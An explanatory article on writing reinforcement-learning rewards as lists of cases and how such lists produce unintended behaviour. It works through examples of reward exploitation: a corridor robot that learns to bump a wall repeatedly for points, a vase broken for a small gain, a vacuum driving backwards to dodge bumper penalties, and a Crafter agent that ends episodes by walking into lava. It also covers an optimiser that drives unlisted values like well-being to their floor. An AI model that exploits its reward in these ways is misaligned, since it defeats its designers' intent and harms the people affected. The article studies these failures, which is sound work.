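# Specifying rewards by listing cases, and the unintended behaviour it can produce in reinforcement learning

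## What does it mean to specify a reward by listing cases?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can, without being shown examples of correct behaviour. The program receives a number after it acts, and over many attempts it shifts towards the actions that bring larger totals. Someone has to decide beforehand which number it receives in each case, and the reward function is that decision written as a formula or code.

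One natural way to write a reward function is as a list of cases, each assigning a number of points to an action in a given situation. Such a *reward list* is appealing because a person can check each line against common sense. But the program learns from the totals that the lines produce together, so even when every line looks sensible, the behaviour that earns the most points can still be something the list's author never wanted.

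Such lists are common in robotics. *Shape Your Body* (2026), which is about designing robot bodies, trains robots of different shapes to move at a commanded speed using a reward with 23 terms. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (2025) puts the traditional number of terms for humanoid robots at 20 or more, but uses fewer than ten. Language models now often write these rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes the usual procedure as a loop of proposing a reward, training on it, looking at the resulting behaviour and revising the reward. In one run on a simulated button-pressing task, a language model wrote eight reward functions from the same description, and all eight passed an automatic check before training. After training, the robot's success rate ranged from 0% with the worst reward function to 89% with the best.

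### Agents, rewards and returns

The learner is called the *agent*. At each step the world is in some *state*, which is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. The agent picks an *action* and receives a *reward*, which is a single number, and the world moves to a new state. The agent's *policy* is its rule for picking actions.

Robots seldom have access to the whole state. They have a *sensor reading*, and many states can produce the same reading. For example, a bumper can detect contact with a wall without identifying which wall it is. Kaelbling and colleagues (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, give the example of an agent that must get from an office to a printer and treats its observations as if they were states. Any fixed rule for choosing actions from observations then takes infinitely many steps, on average, to reach the printer.

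What the agent maximises is the *return*, the sum of rewards over time with later rewards marked down:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step later and for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. A reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a discount of 0.9 as a one-in-ten chance, at every step, that the game ends for the agent.

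The discount factor strongly affects what the agent learns. Sydora, Er and Muehlebach (2026) demonstrate this to schoolchildren in *Teaching Machine Learning Fundamentals with LEGO Robotics*, using a small wheeled crawler that drags itself along with a two-limb arm. The arm has four positions, and the reward for each arm movement is the distance the crawler travels. When the discount factor is switched off, so that future rewards don't count, the crawler settles on an inferior gait, because a movement that only positions the arm for the next pull earns no reward by itself. When the discount factor is switched on, the crawler learns the best gait.

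The crawler learns by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that dates from 1989. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every state s and action a: an estimate of the return from taking that action there and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the algorithm corrects one cell of the table:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available in that state, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new one. If the agent keeps trying every action in every state, and the step size shrinks at a suitable rate, the table converges on the true values. The best policy is then to take the action with the highest value in each state. The formula uses the number r but not the designer's reason for choosing it.

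### The four parts of a reward list

The written part of the specification is a list of *entries*, each consisting of a condition on the sensor reading or state, an action, and a number, as in "reading clear, action forward: +1".

The *default value* is the reward for every *unlisted case*, meaning every combination of situation and action that no entry mentions. It is usually zero, and often nobody writes it down. For example, the textbook just mentioned describes a world of six states and four actions and lists rewards such as −1, −100 and +10 action by action. It gives no number for moving left from three of the six states, and readers assume zero without noticing.

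When several entries match at once, the list needs a *combination rule*. The reward might be the sum of their numbers, or the number in the first entry that matches. Weighted sums are the norm. Most of the machine-written rewards in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* are weighted sums, and later rounds of revision mainly adjust the weights. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, treat the combination as a separate decision, which the designer makes only after choosing the terms. They also use a weighted sum, and they point out that multiplying all the weights by the same positive number makes no difference. Only the ratios between entries matter, so a list with rewards of +10 and −10 produces the same policy as one with +1 and −1.

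The rule for combining terms can be more complicated. *Shape Your Body* adds up most of its weighted terms, replaces the sum with zero if it is negative, and then adds a small constant reward for being "alive". Penalties can cancel what the robot earns by keeping to the commanded speed, but they can't take that sum below zero. A designer may also split up the task itself, as Mahadevan and Connell did with OBELIX, a robot that learned several component behaviours for pushing boxes. The designer then needs a rule for choosing which behaviour to use.

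The *exploration bonus* is an optional extra reward for situations or actions that the agent has seldom tried or cannot yet predict. It changes the reward list because it adds to the quantity that the agent maximises. Many agents explore without a bonus by occasionally taking a random action, which leaves the list unchanged.

Put together, the reward for action a in state s is

R(s, a) = C(numbers of all matching entries) + B(s, a),

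where C is the combination rule and B the exploration bonus, if there is one. If no entry matches, the default value takes the place of C. Terms in modern robotics fit the same scheme with a small adjustment. The penalty on vertical speed in *Shape Your Body*, for instance, applies at every step and grows with the speed, so its condition always holds and its number varies.

### A list for a simulated robot

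Paul Smaldino, then an anthropologist at the University of California, Davis, published a small reward list with his reasoning in *Does Learning Imply a Decrease in the Entropy of Behavior?*, a paper he first wrote in 2009 for a graduate course. He was studying whether behaviour becomes more predictable as an organism learns, and borrowed the robot from another project for convenience. The robot is a simulated square, 12 cm wide, in a white arena of 100 by 126.3 cm with a black border. Four sensors on its underside, one at each corner, detect whether the floor is light or dark. This gives 2⁴ = 16 possible readings, of which only nine occurred. The robot has five moves: forward, left, right, about-face, and staying put.

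Only two kinds of move earn points. Going forward earns one point for every 10 cm, up to a limit of 100 cm in a single move. A turn earns points if it clears the robot's path, meaning that at least one front sensor was over the border before the turn and neither is afterwards. A quarter turn that does this earns two points, and an about-face earns one. Smaldino gave the about-face fewer points to keep the robot from simply driving back and forth. All other moves earn zero, including attempts to drive over the border, which the simulation blocks.

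Sixteen readings and five moves make 80 cases. Moving forward can earn points only in the four readings where both front sensors detect white. Smaldino lists three readings from which a turn can earn points, and there are three kinds of turn, which makes nine cases. So 13 of the 80 cases can earn points, and the other 67 earn nothing. Strictly, there are more than 80 cases, because the reward for a turn also depends on the reading after it. Filling in such a table by hand quickly becomes impractical as sensors are added. With ten light sensors instead of four, the same five moves would give 5,120 cases, and with twenty, more than five million. Designers instead write a few rules for the cases they have in mind and let the default value cover the rest.

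The robot's algorithm was simpler than Q-learning and settled on the move with the highest immediate reward for each reading. In a trial of 502 moves, it went through eight policies, reaching the last at move 93. Smaldino then ran each policy for 200 moves without further learning and added up the points. The total rose up to the sixth policy and then fell. The seventh policy differed from the sixth only for one reading, where a left turn replaced the about-face.

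Smaldino's explanation is that the left turn probably earned two points where the about-face earned one, but that it also led to more quarter turns and shorter forward runs. A full forward run earns ten points, so the one-point difference between turns is small compared with the difference in what follows them. If he is right, the lower reward for the about-face broke up the back-and-forth movement, as he had intended, but the robot ended up with fewer points. This was a single learning trial, though he considered it fairly typical.

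### The corridor robot

In a smaller example, we can work out every total by hand. A robot stands in a corridor with a wall at each end. It has one contact sensor, on its front, which reads either *clear* or *contact*. It has three actions: forward, back and turn round. After turning away from one wall, the robot needs five forward moves to reach the other, where the reading changes to *contact*. The discount factor is 0.9. The designer wants the robot to patrol, which means to keep crossing the corridor, turning round at each wall.

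Two readings and three actions make six cases. List A has entries for two of them:

- reading clear, action forward: +1
- reading contact, action forward: −1
- everything else: 0

Start counting at a moment of contact. A robot that patrols turns round, for 0, and then makes five forward moves at +1 each. It is now in contact with the opposite wall, in the same position as before but at the other end. If V is the return from contact, then

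V = 0 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶V.

The five powers in the middle add up to 3.6856, and 0.9⁶ is 0.5314, so V = 3.6856 / (1 − 0.5314), or about 7.87.

The robot could also shuttle against the wall: back off one step, for 0, drive forward again, for +1, and be in contact once more after two moves. Its return W satisfies

W = 0 + 0.9 + 0.9²W,

so W = 0.9 / 0.19, or about 4.74. Finally, it could keep pushing at the wall for −1 every time, and the return would be −1 / 0.1 = −10. Patrolling is best, as the designer intended.

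Patrolling would also be best with any other discount factor above zero. It yields the rewards 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1 and so on, while shuttling yields 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Shuttling never earns more than patrolling at any step.

Now suppose the designer watches the early stages of training, when the robot still moves more or less at random, and sees it spend a lot of time with its nose against the wall. It seems reasonable to encourage it to get away. List B is List A with one more entry:

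- reading contact, action back: +1

The return from patrolling stays as it was, because a robot on patrol never backs away from anything. Shuttling now earns +1 for the step back and +1 for the step forward:

W = 1 + 0.9 + 0.9²W,

which gives W = 1.9 / 0.19 = 10.

| What the robot does from contact | Rewards under List A | Return | Rewards under List B | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, … | 7.87 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, … | 7.87 |
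| Shuttles against the wall | 0, 1, 0, 1, … | 4.74 | 1, 1, 1, 1, … | 10 |
| Keeps pushing at the wall | −1, −1, −1, … | −10 | −1, −1, −1, … | −10 |

The best policy under List B is to back off one step, drive into the wall, and repeat. The designer added the +1 for backing away to teach the robot to escape from collisions, but the robot can earn it only when it is touching the wall, so the entry rewards collisions. Changing the discount factor or lengthening the corridor doesn't help, because shuttling now earns the highest reward on the list at every step.

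A smaller reward would have helped. If the new entry gives a reward of b instead of 1, shuttling is worth (b + 0.9) / 0.19, which is below 7.87 as long as b is less than about 0.59. That threshold depends on the length of the corridor, the discount factor and the reward for going forward, so no one could work it out from the entry alone.

These figures assume that the learner knows where it is in the corridor, or at least compares the returns of whole runs. A learner whose Q-table has rows only for the two sensor readings could not distinguish patrolling from shuttling under List A. Backing and turning both earn 0 under that list and both lead to the reading clear, so the update formula pulls their two cells towards the same value. This learner may or may not learn the right behaviour under List A. Under List B, its value for backing is exactly 1 higher than its value for turning, so it learns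 the wrong behaviour, as does the learner that the figures assume.

### Why the entries mislead their readers

List B looks harmless because a reader takes its entries as comments on single moves, such as that pushing at a wall is wrong and backing away from it is right. This is a good way to instruct a person, and Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, tested whether people also give rewards this way. They distinguished a learner that treats feedback as a signal of whether its last action was correct from one that maximises the feedback it will collect over time. The two behave alike if the second learner gives no weight to future feedback. Otherwise they can behave differently, and they do when some loop of actions leads back to its starting point with a net gain.

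In the first experiment, 39 people recruited online trained virtual dogs to walk into a house along a path and to stay out of the garden. Each of 24 trials showed one move by a different dog, and the participant responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) through doing nothing (0) to a few treats (+1). Ho and colleagues added up each person's responses around a loop of six moves that follows the path and cuts back through the garden. The sum was positive for 36 of the 39 participants, and the average was +1.20. A dog that maximised treats could therefore have kept circling the loop without ever entering the house. Seventeen participants tended to reward a dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the door, so it could have collected treats just by pacing up and down. Only one person gave feedback suited to a dog that maximises treats.

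A belief that dogs can't look ahead probably doesn't explain these results, since 92% of the participants said that a dog would rather have two scoldings followed by four praises than nothing. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days. Some reduced their praise as the dog improved. Fewer participants than in the first experiment, 24 of the 37, gave rewards that made the loop a net gain, with an average of +0.67. Practice with one learner seems to weaken the habit without removing it. The participants trained an imaginary dog using a slider, and none of them wrote a reward function, so the experiments are evidence about how people commonly think about rewards, not about how often engineers make this mistake.

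Negative numbers can be misread in the same way. In the textbook's six-state world, the action "up carefully" always gives a reward of −1. Two careful climbs take the agent from the bottom left corner to the top left one, where moving left gives a reward of 10 and returns the agent to the bottom. Repeating this loop for ever gives a return of (−1 − 0.9 + 8.1) / (1 − 0.729), or about 22.9, so the −1 is a small penalty to weigh against later rewards. An agent that took it to mean "wrong move" would avoid climbing carefully, and might use the ordinary "up" instead, which has no penalty of its own. But halfway up, the ordinary move has a one-in-ten chance of slipping to the left, and a slip there gives a reward of −100.

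A loop with a net gain is not a defect in itself, either. The patrol in the corridor is such a loop, and the designer wants the robot to go round it indefinitely. List B went wrong because a shorter loop gave more reward. An agent that maximises its return adds each entry to a running total, so whether a move is worth making depends on all the other entries and on where the move leads.

### Misspecified, underspecified and overspecified lists

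It would be useful to have exact terms for the ways in which a list can miss its purpose. Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025), in *Goals vs. Rewards*, needed them for a user study with people outside the field, and worked them out for worlds without chance. A *trace*, in their vocabulary, is the sequence of states and actions that a policy produces from the starting state. The designer has one target trace in mind. An objective, which may be a reward function or a goal, is then

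- *correctly specified* if the target trace results from an optimal solution, and *misspecified* if it does not;
- *underspecified* if other optimal solutions would produce other traces;
- *overspecified* if it is not underspecified, but a smaller correct objective exists that is not underspecified either.

The reward functions of Rani and colleagues are reward lists as defined here. Each entry assigns a number to a pair consisting of a fact about the state and an action. Pairs without a number count as zero, and the reward is the sum of the entries that apply. The size of a reward function here is the number of its non-zero entries.

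If patrolling is the target, List B is misspecified. An empty list is correctly specified, because every policy earns zero and so every policy, including patrolling, is optimal. For the same reason, it is as underspecified as a list can be. Rani and colleagues use an all-zero reward like this in one of their proofs. A correctly specified list therefore doesn't guarantee the intended behaviour. With the empty list, the designer gets patrolling only if the agent happens to pick it.

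List A is correct, and patrolling is its only optimal solution, but it is overspecified because the single entry of +1 for going forward when clear is enough. Without the −1 for driving forward in contact, a push at the wall would earn 0 and use up a step. A robot that pushed once and then patrolled would get 0.9 × 7.87, or about 7.08, which is less than the 7.87 it would get for turning round at once.

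The −1 can still speed up learning. In a Q-table that starts with zeros everywhere, it marks pushing at the wall as a bad choice after the first attempt. Without it, the robot learns to avoid the wall only once the value of turning round has spread back through the table. But a surplus entry can also do harm when circumstances change. If somebody fitted the corridor with a swing door, the −1 would discourage the robot from pushing it open. Rani and colleagues warn that overspecification may shut out solutions the designer had not thought of, while underspecification may lead to unexpected behaviour.

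The definitions have two practical limits. They compare a list with one exact trace, so a list can count as "underspecified" even if the designer would be happy with any of several routes and nothing is wrong with the list. They also cover only optimal solutions. Smaldino's robot used an algorithm that considered only the next reward, and it ended up with a policy that earned less than one it had already found. Classifying its list would not have revealed this problem.

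## What happens in situations the list leaves out?

In List A, as in Smaldino's table, most combinations of situation and action have no entry of their own. A case can be missing for three reasons. The agent may meet it in training although nobody assigned it a value. The robot's sensors may be unable to distinguish it from another case, so no entry could apply to it alone. Or the case may not have existed where the designer wrote and tested the list. Adding an entry fixes the gap only when the designer knows about the case and the robot can detect it.

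### Cases that nobody gave a value

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) describes a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase. The paper explains that a reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment may implicitly express indifference to all the others. In this case, the robot's reward is the same whether or not the vase breaks, even though the designer didn't intend to treat those outcomes as equal.

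Suppose that delivering the box earns 10 points, everything else earns the usual default of zero, and the discount factor is 0.9. The straight path takes five moves and breaks the vase on the third. The path around the vase takes seven. Going straight returns 10 × 0.9⁴, or about 6.56, and going round returns 10 × 0.9⁶, or about 5.31, so the robot breaks the vase for a gain of 1.25. With a discount factor of 0.99, the gain shrinks to 0.19, but the robot still breaks the vase because there is no penalty for doing so. Amodei and colleagues make the more general point that an agent might cause major disruption for even a tiny advantage in its task.

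An entry of −2 for breaking the vase would be enough to deter the robot at a discount factor of 0.9. The penalty arrives on the third move, so it counts for 1.62, more than the 1.25 the robot saves. But the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and the designer would need an entry for each of these. The designer wanted something like "move the box, subject to common sense", and common sense is hard to write as a list.

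Leaving something out of the list matters only if the destructive way of doing the task also earns more reward, and an agent usually has no reason to seek out vases. Still, Amodei and colleagues give a reason to expect side effects to be bad on average. The present state of a place may reflect what people want, so a disturbance is more likely to spoil it than to improve it. This is plausible for an office or a home, though they don't measure it. People can also disagree about a side effect. *Be Considerate* (2021) points out that an effect good for one agent may be bad for another.

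Penalising change in general would avoid the need to list the things to protect, but Amodei and colleagues found a problem with each version they considered. If the penalty grows with the distance from the initial state, the robot will resist changes that other people make. If the comparison is with what would have happened had the robot done nothing, someone has to define "nothing", and suddenly stopping is hardly passive for a robot carrying a heavy box. Depending on how distance is measured, a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the vase argument into a small test world modelled on the box-pushing game Sokoban. It adds that a penalty relative to inaction may lead an agent to avoid its task, or to finish the task and then restore the outcome that inaction would have produced.

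### Cases that the sensors cannot tell apart

People who write about AI often repeat a story about a Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its owner connected it to a neural network so that it would learn to get around without bumping into things. The reward encouraged speed and discouraged hits on the bumper sensors. The robot learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back.

The story gives no numbers, but invented ones show why this would happen. Suppose each step of progress earns +1, each bumper hit earns −5, and one step in ten ends in a collision and makes no progress, whichever way the robot is facing. Over ten steps, driving forward earns 9 − 5 = 4 points on average, while driving backwards earns 9 because the list penalises only collisions that the bumper registers. Increasing the penalty to −50 widens the gap, since forward driving then loses 41 points and backward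 driving still earns 9. Driving forward without collisions would earn 10, but a robot whose only sensor is a bumper can't detect an obstacle before touching it.

Adding an entry for rear collisions would not fix this list, because the robot cannot detect them. The designer could add a sensor or penalise all backward movement, even when it is harmless. The corridor robot cannot detect rear collisions either. Its only sensor is at the front, so it reads *clear* whether the robot backs through open corridor or into a wall. List A avoids rewarding these collisions only because it gives no points for backing up when the reading is *clear*.

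The evidence for the Roomba story is thin. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a catalogue by the AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna, traces it to a single tweet, shared by a Tumblr blog, from an account named Custard Smingleigh. The number in the tweet's address dates it to November 2018. The catalogue lists a paper or video for most of its cases, but neither for this one. Krakovna says in *Specification gaming examples in AI* that she collected her examples from existing lists, so an example's inclusion in the catalogue doesn't independently confirm it.

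Nautilus' *Don't Fear the Robot* supports one detail of the Roomba story, because in it a designer of the Roomba describes a front bumper with switches that close when the robot hits something. The catalogue also contains a similar published case from 2004, in which Peter Vamplew's Lego robot, rewarded for staying on a track, learned to reverse along a straight stretch by alternating left and right turns. The Roomba story is therefore believable, and unlike most folklore it has a first-person source. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* concludes that another popular cautionary tale, about a neural network that learned to detect the time of day instead of tanks, probably never happened. But the source for the Roomba story is a tweet that includes no reward function, learning algorithm or recording, so nobody can check it, and the story serves better as an illustration than as evidence.

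### A written reward as evidence of the intended one

A list may work well everywhere the designer tried it and fail when a robot meets something new. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagine an engineer, Alice, who builds a robot that drives to a target. She expects lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a classifier to recognise them and writes a reward for reaching the target quickly and keeping off the grass. Then the robot comes across lava. The classifier was never trained on lava, so its output is meaningless. The reward depends on that output, so it is arbitrary, and the robot might drive straight into the lava.

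They propose that the robot treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants, not as the definition of it. The reward is good evidence only for the kind of world she had in mind. Her training world contained no lava, so a reward with a lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there as the one she wrote. The robot therefore can't infer from the missing penalty whether she minds lava.

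To make this precise, they describe each route by its features φ, such as the number of grass cells it crosses, and score it with a weighted sum w·φ. Alice has the true weights w* in mind but writes down w̃. The model assumes that she is a good but fallible designer, who is more likely to write a reward the better the resulting behaviour is by her own standards:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ stands for the average features of the routes that the robot takes in the training world when it follows w̃. The number β expresses how reliable Alice is. At β = 0 she writes rewards at random, and at a high β she almost always writes one of the best. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that she had some particular weights w in mind:

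P(w* = w | w̃) ∝ P(w) exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

P(w) is the probability the robot gave w beforehand, and Z(w) is the sum of the same exponential over all the rewards Alice could have written.

A small example shows what the robot can learn this way. In it, β is 1, there is no discounting, and each dirt cell has a reward of −1. In the training world, one route to the target crosses three dirt cells and two grass cells, and another crosses seven dirt cells. Alice values a grass cell at either −1 or −4, both equally likely beforehand, and she can write down either number. She writes −4, and the robot takes the dirt route.

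If she meant −4, the dirt route is worth −7 to her. The robot would have crossed the grass if she had written −1, and that route would be worth −11 to her. The probability that she would write −4 is then e⁻⁷ / (e⁻⁷ + e⁻¹¹), or 0.98. If she meant −1, the dirt route is still worth −7 but the grass route is worth −5, and the probability that she would write −4 falls to 0.12. The robot can therefore assign a probability of 0.98 / (0.98 + 0.12), or about 89%, to her having meant −4.

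Now suppose a lava cell could be worth −10 or +10 to her, again with equal probability. No route in the training world crosses lava, so every one of these calculations multiplies the lava weight by zero. The robot therefore still assigns the two values equal probability.

The robot still has to act sensibly on that knowledge. Say it can reach the target by crossing four dirt cells and one lava cell, or by going round over seven dirt cells. The average lava weight is 0, so the lava route scores −4 on average and the detour −7. A robot that maximised its expected reward would drive into the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the robot draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route that does best under the least favourable of them. The lava route then scores −14, so the robot takes the detour.

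### The lava experiments and the price of caution

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a simulated grid called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps also contained 5% lava. They compared the share of runs in which a robot entered a lava cell when it used their method and when it took the written reward literally.

In the simplest version, the robot had a ready-made indicator for each type of terrain, including lava. Another version imitated ambiguous sensors by giving the robot two that always agreed in training. In the test, one registered lava as grass and the other registered it as the target. A robot that took its reward literally might head for the lava if the reward relied on the wrong sensor. With inverse reward design, the robot treated a reward based on the other sensor as an equally good explanation of Alice's choice, so it went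 to a target on which both sensors agreed. In both versions, the method led to fewer runs ending up in lava.

In two harder versions, the robot had no terrain indicators and instead observed 50 numbers for each cell, whose distribution depended on the terrain. The simulated designer had 1,000 samples of grass, dirt and target, worth −0.2, +0.1 and +1, and had forgotten that lava might exist. When the designer fitted the reward directly to the 50 numbers, the results resembled those of the simpler versions. When the designer first trained a classifier and attached the reward to its output, every method did much worse. The classifier assigns every cell to a known category, so it has a fair chance of labelling at least one lava cell as a target.

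This protection also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. If the unknown cell in the example above held gold worth +10, the robot would still go round it and score −7 instead of +6. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and expect that robots will need to ask the designer follow-up questions. The worst-case rule also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to the features can change which route looks safest, even though it makes no difference to ordinary planning. The researchers tried several reference points, and the average features of the training routes worked best.

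Finding Z(w) also takes a lot of computation, because the robot has to work out how it would have behaved under every reward that Alice might have written, and each of these is a separate planning problem. The experiments used two approximations. One takes a limited sample of possible rewards. The other treats the written reward as if Alice had demonstrated the resulting behaviour β times, then applies a standard method for inferring rewards from demonstrations. Both still solve planning problems explicitly, which is a bottleneck in complex environments. The overall method also can't be expected to work if the robot's prior includes nothing close to the true reward. This could easily happen if, for example, the features were raw colour values and the reward had to be a weighted sum of them.

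No human designers took part in these experiments, but in 2018 Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan tested a related method with people in *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer*. Participants wrote a separate reward for each of several training environments, and the program treated all of these as evidence about one common reward. In a grid world and a task with a robot arm, this took 51.4% less time on average than writing one reward for all the environments. Regret, the shortfall from the best possible score, was also 69.8% lower in new environments. In the grid-world study, which had 30 participants, treating the single reward as evidence also reduced its regret, though separate rewards still did better. These results support treating a reward written by a person as evidence rather than taking it literally. But the participants adjusted sliders for features they were given,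 so the study doesn't show what happens when nobody has thought of a feature.

### How much an omission can cost

Leaving things out is not always carelessness. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers of AI systems with people who draw up contracts: both have to translate their goals into something they can actually implement, and lose part of them on the way. If some omissions are unavoidable, it matters how bad the consequences can get. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a theorem about this, for a robot that keeps optimising an incomplete objective. They assume the following:

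- The world has L attributes that people care about, and their utility U rises with each one.
- The attributes compete for limited resources. Only states with C(s) ≤ 0 are possible, where the function C also rises with every attribute.
- Each attribute has a floor below which it cannot fall.
- The robot's objective rises with each attribute that it mentions, but it mentions fewer than L of them.
- The robot changes the world gradually until its objective is as high as it can get.

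Their example is a system that recommends content. It has four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, which represents the limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and quality into the objective. Suppose diversity and well-being start high, at 7 each, and no attribute can fall below zero.

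| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Robot's objective | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first, optimizing the incomplete objective raises people's utility, which peaks at 20. After that, every further gain in the objective lowers utility. The last step adds 0.14 to the objective and takes 1.86 off utility because, as in the vase example, the objective gives no weight to what it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the robot settles in some final state, every attribute the objective leaves out will be at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could still reduce it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes.

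The harm depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. Suppose there are two attributes, revenue x and well-being y, and utility is x + y. Revenue of x uses x² units of a shared resource, well-being of y uses y units, and there are 100 units in all. A robot that maximises only revenue pushes well-being to its minimum. If that minimum is 0, revenue and utility both reach 10. If it is −300, revenue reaches 20 and utility falls to −280. If it is −800, revenue reaches 30 and utility falls to −770.

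The main theorem gives the conditions under which losses can grow without limit in this way. Suppose that for every utility level u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Then, however low u is, a low enough floor on any attribute missing from an incomplete objective of the kind described guarantees that utility eventually falls to u or below. Conversely, if any of these sets is not compact, there is an incomplete objective on which the robot can keep improving its score without this guaranteed loss. Loosely, compactness means that changing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns and rising costs tend to produce this condition.

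The theorem doesn't apply when trade-offs never get worse. If utility is x + y and the constraint is x + y ≤ 10, a robot that maximises x removes one unit of y for each unit of x it adds, so utility stays at 10. The theorem also doesn't apply if the omitted attribute needs none of the shared resource, because the robot then gains nothing by reducing it. High floors limit the loss, as in the table. The theorem covers only where the robot ends up, not how soon it gets there, and a robot that stopped at the second row of the table would have done exactly what people wanted.

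Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a robot that keeps every unmentioned attribute constant. Such a robot can't do the damage described above, and if its objective agrees with utility on the other attributes, anything it does to raise its objective also raises utility. In the table's starting state, though, it can gain nothing, because diversity and well-being already take up 98 of the 100 units and the other two attributes are as well balanced as they can be. It would also have to hold constant many things that nobody has listed for it.

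Alternatively, the designers can revise the objective as the robot works. They should name the attributes for which a little more of the resource currently adds the most utility. In the starting state, these are revenue and quality. Once all four attributes are at 5, there is nothing left to gain, so the designers should switch the robot off. This works only if the robot never reduces an attribute without using the freed resources for its objective. Otherwise, it could destroy any amount of well-being for a negligible gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once.

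The two ideas work best together. If the robot holds everything else constant, the designers can first name revenue and well-being, which moves both to 5, and then quality and diversity, which also move to 5. Utility rises from 16 to 20 without ever falling. However, this requires the designers to know all four attributes and their current values, and if they let the robot act between revisions, it must not change the world faster than they can respond.

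## How does the default value change what is learned?

The robot broke the vase because a default of zero made a broken vase worth as much as an intact one. Many designers set the default above or below zero, using a small penalty on every step to make an agent hurry or a small bonus to keep a walking robot on its feet. In a task that never ends, raising or lowering every reward by the same amount doesn't change which behaviour is best. But if the agent can end the task, raising the rewards can make it avoid the goal, and lowering them can make it end the task as quickly as possible. The default also affects how long the agent takes to find the goal for the first time.

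### Tasks that never end

Adding a constant c to every reward in a task without an end raises the return of every policy by the same amount, c + γc + γ²c + …, which is c/(1 − γ), so the best policy doesn't change. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) includes a proof that the differences between the values of individual actions don't change either.

Adding 1 to every reward in List A, for example, raises each return by 10. Patrolling goes from 7.87 to 17.87, shuttling from 4.74 to 14.74, and pushing at the wall from −10 to 0.

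Changing only the default alters its size relative to the listed rewards, which stay the same. If the default in List A rises from 0 to 1, a robot that keeps turning on the spot earns 1 at every step, the same as a robot on patrol. With a default of 2, turning on the spot gives a return of 20, while patrolling gives about 12.1. So even in an endless task, the default has to stay below the rewards for the behaviour the designer wants.

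### Quitting early

Most training takes place in *episodes*, which end when the agent reaches a goal, falls over or runs out of time. A constant c added to every reward is then received only while the episode lasts. Over T steps it adds c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) to the return, where γ is the discount factor, or cT without discounting. The constant therefore favours longer episodes if it is positive and shorter ones if it is negative.

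Suppose the default is −1, there is no discounting, and a goal worth +10 is n steps away. The agent receives −1 on each of the first n − 1 steps and 10 on the last, so its return is 11 − n. A pit one step away also ends the episode, and no entry covers it, so stepping into it returns −1. If the goal is five steps away, going there returns 6, so the agent does. At 12 steps the two options are equal, and beyond that the agent prefers the pit. Raising the reward for the goal to 100 only moves the break-even point to 102 steps.

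Something similar happened in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained an agent that earned 1 point the first time it completed each of 22 achievements, such as collecting a diamond. It also gained or lost 0.1 points for each unit of health it gained or lost, and it could have at most nine units. If it starved to death from full health, it therefore lost 0.9 points in total, but if it walked into lava, the episode ended without it losing any points. The agent ended 69.0% of 10,000 test episodes by walking into lava.

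As an episode went on, the agent had fewer achievements left to collect, while its health could still fall. Losing a unit of health and later regaining it still left the agent slightly worse off, because discounting shrinks the later gain. Just before the agent entered the lava, its estimate of its future reward was negative in 71.84% of cases. Food, water or energy was running low in 99.2% of cases, but in 57.2% the agent still had full health, so it ended the episode before its health began to fall.

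These figures alone don't show that the agent entered the lava to avoid losses. In more than a quarter of cases its estimate was not negative, and some of those entries may have been mistakes. But Naderi and colleagues also trained an agent with a penalty of −2 for dying, and it stopped ending episodes this way. It also did much better at the two hardest achievements, collecting a diamond and eating a ripe plant, so quitting early had also kept the original agent from earning achievements.

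A designer can introduce a step penalty without meaning to. *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) adds an artificial fear signal to make an agent avoid dangerous states. The signal is always slightly negative, so it acts as a step penalty, and the best policy becomes ending the episode.

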